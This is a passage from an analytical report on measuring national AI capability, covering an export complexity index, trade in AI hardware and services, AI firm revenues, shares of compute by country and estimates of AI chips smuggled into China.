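If optical instruments make up 2 percent of a country's exports and 1 percent of the world's, the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in them is 2. An RCA above 1 counts as a specialization.

Moon and colleagues then give each good a complexity weight, *q*, which they derive from trade patterns rather than engineering. Broadly, a product scores high if few countries specialize in it and those countries also specialize in other uncommon products. The weight runs from 0 for the simplest of all traded products to 1 for the most complex.

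A country's raw score, *F*, is the sum of the weights of the goods in which it specializes. Equivalently,

*F* = number of specializations × their average complexity

The final step puts the scores on a common scale:

AECI = (*F* − average *F*) ÷ standard deviation of *F*

The average and standard deviation are calculated across 162 economies in 2023, all with at least $1 billion of exports and at least one specialization. An economy with an AECI of 3 is three standard deviations above the average.

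| Economy, 2023 | Specializations | Average complexity | *F* | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 0.691 | 44.2 | 4.00 |
| China | 66 | 0.623 | 41.1 | 3.67 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.654 | 39.9 | 3.54 |
| United States | 53 | 0.656 | 34.8 | 2.99 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.666 | 34.6 | 2.98 |
| South Korea | 40 | 0.692 | 27.7 | 2.24 |

A plain count of specializations would put China first. Japan leads on *F* only because its goods are more complex on average, and China would need about five more specializations of its usual complexity to catch up. Across all 162 economies, *F* correlates with the plain count at 0.997, so the weights make very little difference. For most purposes, the index is a count of product lines from a list that includes valves, brushes and plastic boxes.

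Each good adds at most 1 to a country's *F*, however much of it the country exports. Taiwan's dominance in servers therefore adds no more than a modest specialization in an equally complex type of valve would. This is why the United States ranks just ahead of Taiwan in an index of hardware exports, though it would fall behind if it lost a single specialization of average complexity.

#### The United States below 1

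Moon and colleagues also calculate RCA for all 103 goods together. The US figure is 0.858. The goods made up 12.44 percent of world exports in 2023, so their share of US exports was

0.858 × 12.44% = 10.7%

The United States therefore exports less of these goods than its size as an exporter would suggest, even though it specializes in more than half of them. This is because the goods differ enormously in value, and the country is above average in many small categories but presumably below average in some of the largest.

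The United States can make these goods well and still have an RCA below 1, because the formula counts only exports. It leaves out a chip that an American data centre buys from an American factory, but includes exports of soybeans, oil and gold. A jump in gold exports can therefore lower a country's apparent specialization in computers. US gold exports rose from $36 billion in the first seven months of 2025 to $79 billion in the same period of 2026. Computers, accessories and semiconductors made up 9.2 percent of US goods exports in the 2026 period, and would have made up 9.8 percent if gold were excluded.

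#### The test on 141 economies

The paper also scores each country's potential to expand into listed goods in which it doesn't yet specialize. The score is the average, across these goods, of each good's complexity multiplied by its relatedness to the country's current specializations. Two goods are closely related if countries that specialize in one tend to specialize in the other. China has the most potential by this measure, followed by Italy and Germany. Vietnam's best-placed candidate for expansion is memory chips.

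The paper compared 141 economies' average potential in 2007–2011 with the change in their exports by 2019–2023 to see whether potential comes before growth. It controlled for income per person, the overall complexity of each country's exports and the starting level of each outcome.

| Change in | Coefficient on potential | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI goods' share of exports | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| AECI | 0.865 | 0.29 |
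| Number of specializations | 16.5 | 0.13 |

In countries whose potential was 0.1 higher, the share of AI goods in exports changed by about 1.6 percentage points more. A result this far from zero would be unlikely if there were no relationship (p = 0.011), and the p-value is also below the stricter threshold used to account for running three tests. The other two estimates are too imprecise to show whether a relationship exists.

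This is weak support for using the index to forecast. The only clear result is for export share, which can rise because prices rise, without any new ability. The relationship was also fitted to past data and not tested on later years. The paper warns that gross exports may include re-exports and imported inputs, and that AECI measures only a country's position relative to others, so a country's score can fall even when the country improves.

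### Prices and the 2026 boom

The index's data end before most of the recent boom. The table shows goods trade in October 2026, with changes from a year earlier. The South Korean figures come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's October exports nearly double on semiconductor surge* (2026). The US changes compare Osmonbekov's figures with official data for October 2025.

| | Exports | Change | Imports | Change |
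|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $215.8 billion | +11% | $365.3 billion | +42% |
| South Korea | $115.3 billion | +94% | $72.8 billion | +36% |
| Taiwan | $96.8 billion | +59% | $68.9 billion | +75% |

South Korea's semiconductor exports rose 259 percent from a year earlier to $56.4 billion. No chip industry can more than triple its output in a year, and Xinhua links the jump to higher prices for memory chips. Taiwan's finance ministry also gave higher electronics prices as one reason for record exports in August, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026). High prices show that buyers badly want what a country makes, but not that it has learned to make anything new.

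Price rises can even lower a country's AECI. Suppose South Korea had an RCA of 1.5 in an optical instrument, and its exports of that instrument stayed flat while its total exports grew by 94 percent. If world trade didn't change, the RCA would fall to about 0.8 and the instrument would no longer count as a specialization. World trade did grow, so the real effect would be smaller, but a boom in memory chips could still make South Korea look less capable in AI goods.

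### Exports for supply chains, imports for construction

Export data are well suited to questions about supply chains, such as whose hardware the AI build-out depends on or what a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt. They work best when analysts examine one product at a time and check where its inputs come from. A high export total for Mexico, for example, shows that closing the border would delay American data centres, even if Taiwanese factories made the most valuable parts.

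Imports are better evidence than exports of how fast a country is building data centres, provided it buys most of its hardware abroad. That is largely true of the United States, but less true of China as its own chips improve. The US Census Bureau also publishes import figures quickly. It released its first estimate for October on 27 November, and capital goods, which include computers and semiconductors, accounted for 64 percent of October's rise in imports.

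Some imported hardware is later re-exported, and export figures give an upper limit on how much. The United States imported $429 billion of hardware between January and July 2026. Between $296 billion (if all the computers, accessories and semiconductors it exported were re-exports) and the full $429 billion (if none were) stayed in the country. The lower figure is 111 percent higher than a year earlier and the upper figure is 84 percent higher, so spending on imported hardware roughly doubled. Higher prices account for part of the rise, and estimating the number of chips from dollar values requires further assumptions.

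Analysts can also use these monthly figures to correct forecasts. Earlier in 2026 UNCTAD expected the AI boom to slow, but the October figures show no sign of a slowdown.

The link between imports and data centre construction may weaken, however. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are expanding their factories in the United States as well as Mexico. As their American factories assemble more servers, imports should shift from finished servers to boards and parts. The total value of imports could then fall even if data centres are built just as fast, because it would no longer include that assembly work.

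## AI built into machines or sold over the network

Trade data on servers and chips cover the equipment that trains and runs AI models, but not the models themselves. Some models cross borders inside products that customs records as cars or cameras. Others reach buyers over the internet and never pass through customs.

### Cars, drones, cameras and scanners

Hardware-embedded AI is AI software sold inside a physical product. Customs records do not capture it because the product code describes the machine's physical features, such as its weight or engine type. The declared value is normally the price of the whole machine, with no separate figure for the software.

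The maker can also change the software after the sale. A car that arrives in Norway with simple lane-keeping may get much better driver assistance a year later through an update over the mobile network. Under the draft rules in the IMF's *Chapter 11 Services Account*, software sold across borders counts as a service unless it comes on physical media with a right to use it forever. The same driving software is therefore part of a car export if the factory installs it, a services export if the owner pays a foreign firm to download it, and missing from both sets of figures if it comes in a free update.

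| Product | HS code | What the code covers | Who makes the model | Who designs the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car with driver assistance | 8703.80 | Passenger cars with only an electric motor | The carmaker or a supplier | The carmaker or a supplier |
| Camera drone | 8806.22 or 8806.92 | Drones between 250 grams and 7 kilograms | Usually the drone maker | Often an outside firm |
| Surveillance camera | 8525.89 | Cameras without a code of their own | The camera maker or a software firm | Often an outside firm |
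| CT scanner | 9022.12 | Computed tomography equipment | The scanner maker, plus software firms | Usually an outside firm |

Tesla designs both the driving software and the chip in its cars. Many other carmakers buy the two together from Mobileye, an Israeli firm. A car built in Germany with Mobileye's system counts as a German export, and customs classifies Mobileye's part as electronics. A car's price doesn't measure its software either. In February 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD made driver assistance standard on most of its models in China without raising prices. If it did the same abroad, its exports would contain much more AI, but their value would stay the same.

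The drone codes come closest to recording AI, because they separate drones that fly only by remote control (8806.22) from the rest (8806.92). But the second group includes both drones that follow a fixed list of map points and drones that can recognize and follow a cyclist. The maker's nationality also doesn't show who supplied the technology. DJI, the Chinese firm that dominates the market, used a vision chip from the Silicon Valley company Movidius in its 2016 Phantom 4 drone.

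Many surveillance cameras contain no AI and just send pictures to a server, where another company's software detects faces. Others run this kind of software on the device, but both kinds have the same customs code. Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, bought chips from American firms including Nvidia before the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019.

A CT scanner may use its maker's own model to clean up images, often on standard processors. Years later, the hospital can add another firm's program to detect strokes. Registers of approved medical devices are a better source for such software because they list it by name.

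High exports of these products therefore mainly show that a country is good at making them. The trade figures would look much the same whether the AI inside was excellent or mediocre, domestic or foreign. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, found a related pattern in private investment. Japan's AI companies cluster in robotics, manufacturing and mobility, and Germany's in industrial automation and medical technology. Both countries were strong in those industries before the AI boom.

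### A count of facial-recognition deals

Analysts who want to measure trade in embedded AI have to look for individual sales. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) did this for facial recognition and related surveillance technology sold between 2008 and 2021.

The team started with the 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report on AI surveillance from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A program collected the text of each source and picked out the exporting country, the importing country, the company and the year. Research assistants then checked the results and confirmed 313 deals. The team also searched the websites and news coverage of every firm in the report, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. In case the report had focused on notorious companies, they ran the same search on the 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in Capital IQ, a financial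 database.

The final dataset has 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China leads with 250 and the United States follows with 215. In the narrower category of "smart city" systems, China has 158 and Germany is second with 124.

To test how many deals the program missed, the team read all 206 sources about Google that the program had rejected and found only two that described real deals. That is a good result, but Google is unusually well documented, and the method can find only announced deals. American firms might not announce sales to autocracies, for example, but China's results hardly changed when the team left the United States out of the comparison group.

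China's lead of 35 deals is modest for such a large exporter. Beraja and colleagues base their claim of a comparative advantage on a further finding that, relative to its sales of other advanced technologies, China is more likely than other countries to sell surveillance AI to a given country. They suggest that the Chinese government's demand for surveillance helped firms develop products they could then sell abroad.

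The comparison has a weakness, though, because no trade code exists for AI. The team used deals for AI and customs data for everything else. They matched the other technologies to 16 broad product groups, including all passenger cars (for self-driving vehicles) and all aircraft, so the test partly compares facial recognition with ordinary cars. To make the two kinds of data more comparable, the team looked only at whether two countries trade at all in the main analysis. The results also hold when the team counts deals, but no version measures the deals' value, so a system for one bridge counts as much as one for a whole city.

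The study found a clearer difference between the buyers of Chinese and American AI. The average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 deals with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones, while the average strong democracy had 1.6 with Chinese firms and 2.4 with American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of political unrest.

#### Facial recognition and frontier models

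These exports are a weak guide to which countries can build frontier models. China and the United States are the top two in both exports and model development, but they account for only 28 percent of the deals, and none of the other 34 exporting countries has a laboratory that rivals theirs. Germany, for example, is second in smart-city systems but far from the frontier in general models.

Facial recognition and frontier AI require only partly overlapping skills. A facial-recognition firm needs pictures of faces, cheap cameras and a government customer, while a frontier laboratory needs enormous computing power and a model that can do many kinds of work. If Chinese firms gained their advantage from police demand at home, little of it would carry over to writing software or proving theorems. The dataset also ends in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

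These exports are some evidence that China has many capable engineers and can deploy AI at scale, but they barely help predict who will have the best model next year.

Robots increasingly use general models, but a robot maker can buy or download the model that controls its robots instead of developing it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, had an adjusted net profit of about $87 million, while many of its rivals lose money. The article links China's progress in such machines to supply chains that can make advanced technology cheaply. Unitree's profit is good evidence of that manufacturing strength.

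### AI services in the balance of payments

A country's balance of payments records all transactions between its residents and the rest of the world, including sales of services. Chatbot subscriptions, paid access to a model through a programming interface and cloud computer rentals can all appear there as computer services. They appear only if residents of one country pay residents of another, so a free chatbot with millions of foreign users adds nothing to the recorded total.

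The published categories are too broad to isolate AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) combines cloud computing with data storage, a category that includes photo storage and payroll systems as well as AI. Its share of US computer-services exports grew from 4 percent in 2006 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft prepared by IMF staff. BEA also doesn't know whether many services were delivered online, so it counts services that could be delivered that way, according to its *Digital Economy* page.

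Recorded trade also depends on how the seller organizes its business. The table adapts the working group's examples, in which a customer in country A pays $100 for cloud computing. The last two rows are based on the actual payments.

| Arrangement | What statisticians record | Total services exports |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and data centre both in B | A imports $100 from B | $100 |
| Local subsidiary with a data centre in A | No services trade; $40 of profit sent to B is investment income | $0 |
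| Headquarters in C, data centre in B | A imports $100 from C; C imports $60 from B | $160 |
| Billing office in D, headquarters in C, data centre in B | A imports $100 from D; D imports $100 from C; C imports $60 from B | $260 |

The customer gets the same computing in every row, yet recorded world exports range from zero to $260. A company can increase recorded exports just by opening a billing office. Luxembourg hosts several such offices for cloud firms whose headquarters and cloud-related intellectual property are elsewhere.

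The second row matters most for American firms. When a US cloud company builds a data centre in Japan and sells from it through a Japanese subsidiary, its services stop counting as US exports, so American exports could fall because American firms are succeeding abroad.

If a customer rents a dedicated cloud server on a long contract and bears the operating risk, statisticians treat the customer as the server's economic owner. The statistics can therefore show one company buying a service and another holding equipment, even though both use identical machines in the same building.

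#### Licences and tax

Payments between parts of the same company can again change which country is recorded as the source. OpenAI's customers in the European Economic Area contract with an Irish subsidiary, so a German firm's subscription would normally count as an import from Ireland. What the United States records depends on the arrangement between the subsidiary and its parent.

Suppose the German firm pays $100. If the Irish company then pays $70 for a licence to distribute the software, the United States records the $70 as charges for the use of intellectual property rather than as computer services. If the Irish company owned the rights, it would owe no licence fee, and the United States might record only investment income. In both cases, American engineers could have built the model and American data centres could be running it.

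Taxes give companies a reason to choose one arrangement over another. The working group cites research showing that Ireland and the Netherlands produced 2 percent of the OECD's GDP but 53 percent of its computer-services exports in 2016. An index that used those exports to measure AI capability would mainly reward countries for low corporate taxes.

### What Chinese and American AI firms earn

Analysts can avoid the problem of tax location by assigning each company's total worldwide revenue to the country where it is headquartered. An October 2026 report of this kind, summarized on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

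The research firm Rhodium Group had reached almost the same ratio in September. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) lists Rhodium's figures, which are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Company | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
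| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

The six Chinese firms total $10.5 billion, against $105 billion for the two American ones. Epoch AI's comparison uses the same $105 billion, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). The two estimates may therefore share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

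The ratio covers only eight companies, so it doesn't compare the two countries as a whole. It leaves out Google and Microsoft in the United States and Tencent and Baidu in China. It also includes domestic sales, so it doesn't measure exports.

The result also depends on what counts as AI revenue. Wallstreetcn's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a summary of the Epoch AI report, puts Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products at $1.82 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is $7.3 billion at an annual rate, three times the figure in the table. Using it would raise the Chinese total to $15.4 billion and the ratio to about 15 percent, but a fair comparison would then have to add similar products from American cloud companies.

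Revenue can also understate use when prices are low. Rhodium found that most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, while Anthropic's most expensive models cost about $2 to $4, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵* (2026). ByteDance's cloud business handled almost half of the text that models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, Wallstreetcn reports, but it earned only about $221 million from selling access to models.

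The American lead in revenue is very large. Revenue is good evidence of what customers will pay for, and it matters to forecasters because it can fund the next generation of models. But it doesn't reliably indicate how many people use each country's models, especially when users don't have to pay the developer.

### Chinese models on American chips

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A download involves no payment or customs declaration. Cloud companies outside China can install these models on their own machines and charge customers to use them.

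Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks also serve Chinese models from data centres with American-designed chips. Fortune (2026) reported in July that start-ups and some of the largest US companies were using Chinese models to cut their AI bills.

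Suppose a Brazilian company pays an American provider $100 to use a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips in Virginia. The balance of payments shows a $100 American export to Brazil and nothing for China. If the customer is American, no money crosses a border, so the sale doesn't appear in the trade figures. China's model is spreading in both cases, but the trade figures don't show it.

EconoTimes reports that on one day in September, companies other than Zhipu handled about 75 percent of the use of Zhipu's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among providers. This figure isn't a reliable estimate of the worldwide share because it covers one day on one marketplace, and developers who compare providers there may be more willing than most to use one other than Zhipu.

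Feldgoise and colleagues argue that Chinese laboratories earn direct revenue when their models are used abroad, but Rhodium found that outside cloud providers usually pay them no licence fee, according to Huxiu. The difference may shrink as laboratories negotiate new contracts. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from its Kimi K3 model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its cloud in October under a revenue-sharing deal, Wallstreetcn reports, though the companies haven't disclosed Zhipu's share.

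Even a 30 percent deal would make only part of this activity visible. In the Brazilian example, $30 would go from the United States to China, probably as a charge for intellectual property, while the American export would still be $100. China's recorded income could then rise because of a new contract rather than wider use of its models. To measure how widely Chinese models have spread, forecasters need usage data from the companies that host them, including those outside China.

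### Proposals for better statistics

The IMF's March 2025 draft of the new international balance-of-payments manual has a chapter on digital trade and recommends making computer and information services a separate main category. That would make these services easier to find, but it wouldn't separate AI from other software.

Under the cloud guidance, countries would ideally credit an export to the place where the computing happens. But cloud companies move work between data centres, and sometimes even they can't easily tell where it took place. The working group therefore recommends following the actual payments in most cases, and asks countries to publish which method they use. This is practical, but the location of billing offices will continue to distort the figures.

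The group suggests improving the data by surveying large cloud companies about their sales by country, internal payments and licences. An earlier IMF note recommended trial data collections from the biggest providers. National agencies could also share data so that the two countries' records of a transaction match.

Few companies answered the questions about cloud revenue that BEA added to its 2019 and 2024 surveys of American multinationals. Some that did answer misunderstood the questions and reported any sales they thought had benefited from moving their own computing to the cloud. When Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed member states in September 2025, only about half replied, and many of those said they rely on tax registrations to decide which country a payment belongs to.

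BEA is also studying how to measure AI itself. Its working paper *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses satellite accounts, which are extra tables that gather data on one activity from across many industries. These accounts would help show how much AI the United States produces, but not whose models its customers use.

The cloud guidance includes a sample questionnaire for businesses, with questions on which cloud companies they use, where the data centres are and whether the billing address is somewhere else. It has no question on which AI models they run or who developed them. Adding one would give statisticians a first official estimate of how far Chinese open-weight models have spread, even where no payment reaches China.

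## How much computing power each country has

No public register lists the AI chips in each country, so researchers have to estimate national totals, which they do in three ways. They add up the known large clusters of chips, work out who bought the chips that manufacturers sold, or use customs records to work out where the chips went. China's share of the world's AI computing power is about 15 percent in the cluster count, just over 5 percent in the ownership estimate and about 10 percent in the customs estimate. The American share is above 70 percent in all three.

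### A common unit for different chips

A hundred thousand new chips can do several times as much work as a hundred thousand old ones, so a plain count of chips says little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

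Speed here means the number of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) a chip can do per second. Epoch uses 16-bit speeds for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

A chip's peak speed comes from its specification, but real work runs slower, by an amount that depends on the memory, the links between chips and the software. The choice of unit can also change the result a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Estimates for China are especially uncertain because a growing share of its computing power comes from Huawei chips, whose rated speed may not match their actual speed.

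### Adding up known clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a dataset of individual AI clusters. Each entry can show where a cluster is, who owns it and how much electrical power it needs. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 percent.

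But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and it probably covered a larger share in some countries than in others, because some owners advertise their clusters and others hide them. Low coverage would do little harm if it were equal across countries.

The dataset shows the United States leading China five to one, but the true ratio depends on how much of each country's capacity it covers. If it covered 15 percent of American capacity and 30 percent of China's, the true lead would be ten to one. If it covered only 7.5 percent of China's, with the American share unchanged, the lead would be two and a half to one. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

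### Assigning chip sales to owners

To estimate ownership, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and others have sold, mainly from company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then divides the chips among buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending and its own study of large data centres. Chinese purchases are easier to identify because Nvidia and AMD designed certain chips, such as the H20, to comply with US export rules. Epoch assigns the vast majority of those chips to Chinese companies, along with Huawei's. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median.

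According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

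These shares are by ownership, so a Microsoft data centre in Japan counts as American. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch hasn't identified the "other" owners of a sizeable minority of the world's chips, so the United States must own somewhat more than 71 percent.

The total also includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

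### Converting customs records into chips

In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced an estimate of where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. It combines customs records with data on domestic production, because customs records don't cover chips that stay in the country where they were made, such as Huawei chips sold in China. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

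Customs records give dollar values, so estimating computing power from them requires assuming a price. For example, $1 billion buys 2,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 20,000 chips if every server has eight Nvidia B200s. Epoch's figures imply that a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is about 50,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If the servers cost $500,000 each, the estimate drops to 40,000 H100e. It drops further if some of the money was spent on ordinary servers, which share a customs code with AI servers.

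### Why the three shares differ

| | Clusters | Ownership | Customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Known large machines | Chips sold, by owner | Chips, by location |
| Date | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | 2022 to 2026 |
| United States | About 75% | 71% for five companies alone | 72% |
| China | About 15% | Just over 5% | About 10% |
| Main gap | 80 to 90% of capacity | Smuggled and rented chips | Depends on assumed prices and honest declarations |

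The three Chinese figures measure different things at different dates, so their average is not a meaningful estimate. It comes to 10 percent, which matches the customs estimate only by coincidence.

The date of an estimate matters because the world's total computing power grows so fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. Suppose China really had 15 of the world's 100 units in early 2025, and that the world tripled its stock over the next year while China got 5 percent of the new chips. China would then have 25 units out of 300, or about 8 percent. Its share would have almost halved even though its stock had grown by two-thirds. So the cluster count could have been right when it was made, but its low coverage is reason enough to prefer the later estimates.

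(Epoch also reports a slower doubling time of nine months. That figure is for the computing power sold each quarter, while Emberson's is for the total that has built up.)

The gap between 5 and 10 percent has more to do with what each estimate counts. The ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips by design. An estimate by location can include them if the Chinese importer declared them. This is plausible because the sale breaks American law but not Chinese law. Smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world total on Epoch's median estimate, so including them would explain more than half of the difference. China's share had been falling, so the later date doesn't explain the rest, but new arrivals of foreign chips in 2026 or errors in converting dollars into chips might.

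Someone asking what Chinese companies legally hold should start from 5 percent, and someone asking what sits on Chinese soil should start from 10.

### Mirror statistics and the Malaysian gap

Mirror statistics are the exporter's and the importer's records of the same trade. A large gap between them is a reason to look more closely.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found such a gap in the records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e at the prices and mix of chips in the largest alleged smuggling case.

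Mirror statistics almost never match exactly, however, and several innocent explanations could apply here.

| Explanation | How it could open the gap | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Route | China records where goods were made, but Malaysia records where it sent them. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore is a Malaysian good to China and an export to Singapore in Malaysia's books. | Possibly large |
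| Product codes | Malaysia may record as parts or boards what China records as servers. | Possibly large |
| Transit | Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports. | Possibly large |
| Freight and insurance | Import values usually include them and export values usually don't. | A few percent |
| Timing | Goods can leave in December and arrive in January. | Small over two years |

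Some of the goods may also be ordinary servers, which Chinese companies can buy legally.

Epoch allows for these possibilities by calling the pattern "consistent with" smuggling rather than proof of it. Its main smuggling estimate, published five months earlier, doesn't rely on the gap, so that estimate wouldn't fall if some of the $3.2 billion had an innocent explanation.

The value per server can help test at least one of the explanations. *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), divides the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units and gets $350,000 to $450,000 per server. Ordinary servers are far cheaper, but a server with eight top Nvidia chips sells for about that much. The price also matches a shipment that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026, which held 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, or about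 $407,000 each.

This is good evidence that many of the machines are AI servers, but it doesn't show which route they took or whether a particular server contained chips that needed a licence. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed sales could account for only a small part of that. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. Even at $50,000 each, those chips would total $2 billion.

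A more dramatic figure in the same SemiAnalysis article deserves less weight. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The article attributes this gap to China recording imports by their country of origin, so the ratio shows only that most of these servers reach China through other countries, some of them perhaps legally.

### How many chips have been smuggled

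Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch estimates the figure in two ways. The first starts with about 157,000 chips, equal to some 282,000 H100e, that indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe as diverted or missing. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. Epoch reduces this total because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases.

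The estimate depends most on the scaling for undetected trade. Epoch assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. If 150,000 H100e were left after the reductions, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and just under 200,000 at 80 percent. Nobody has measured the true rate, and Epoch based its guess partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate from this side is about 530,000 H100e.

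Epoch's other approach starts with the market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Press reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and sales per seller could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range.

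Epoch combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases. The combined estimate looks more precise than either one alone, with a lower limit of 290,000 compared with 180,000 and 230,000. The added precision is justified if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but both rely heavily on press reports and probably count some of the same chips, so the published range may be too narrow.

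Other estimates are close, though they are less of a check than they seem.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The newsletter ChinaTalk based its estimate on the one from CNAS, a think tank. Epoch also took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, so all three could share the same mistake.

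Estimates of smuggled chips also use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is close to Epoch's count of 466,000. Epoch's figure of 660,000 H100e is higher because many of those chips are newer and faster than an H100.

Evidence that appeared after April could lower or raise Epoch's estimate of the chips diverted to China. Epoch's second-largest case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore firm now on the US trade blacklist. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of its chips in an audit in late 2025, and Epoch listed them as allegedly diverted, at about 111,000 H100e. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch had already allowed for the possibility that none of these chips went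 to China, so removing them would lower its total by less than 111,000 H100e. Grunewald also cites reporting that one network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, possibly including some of Megaspeed's.

Purchasing records are another source, but the research group C4ADS (2026) covered only six months of them and considers its total almost certainly too low.

#### What a missing third does to China's share

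Chinese companies' recorded share is about 5 percent. If a third of the computing power in China is missing from the records, the recorded part is only two-thirds of the real amount:

5% ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 7.5%

The world total stays the same because Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips and the estimate had attributed them to other owners. Those owners therefore lose the 2.5 points that China gains.

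Working directly from the H100e figures gives a slightly higher share. Adding an estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e to China's recorded stock of about 1.1 million gives nearly 1.8 million, or 8 to 9 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. The low end of Epoch's range gives about 7 percent and the high end about 13 percent. Counting smuggled chips therefore greatly raises estimates of China's computing power but has almost no effect on which country has the most.

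#### The SemiAnalysis figure

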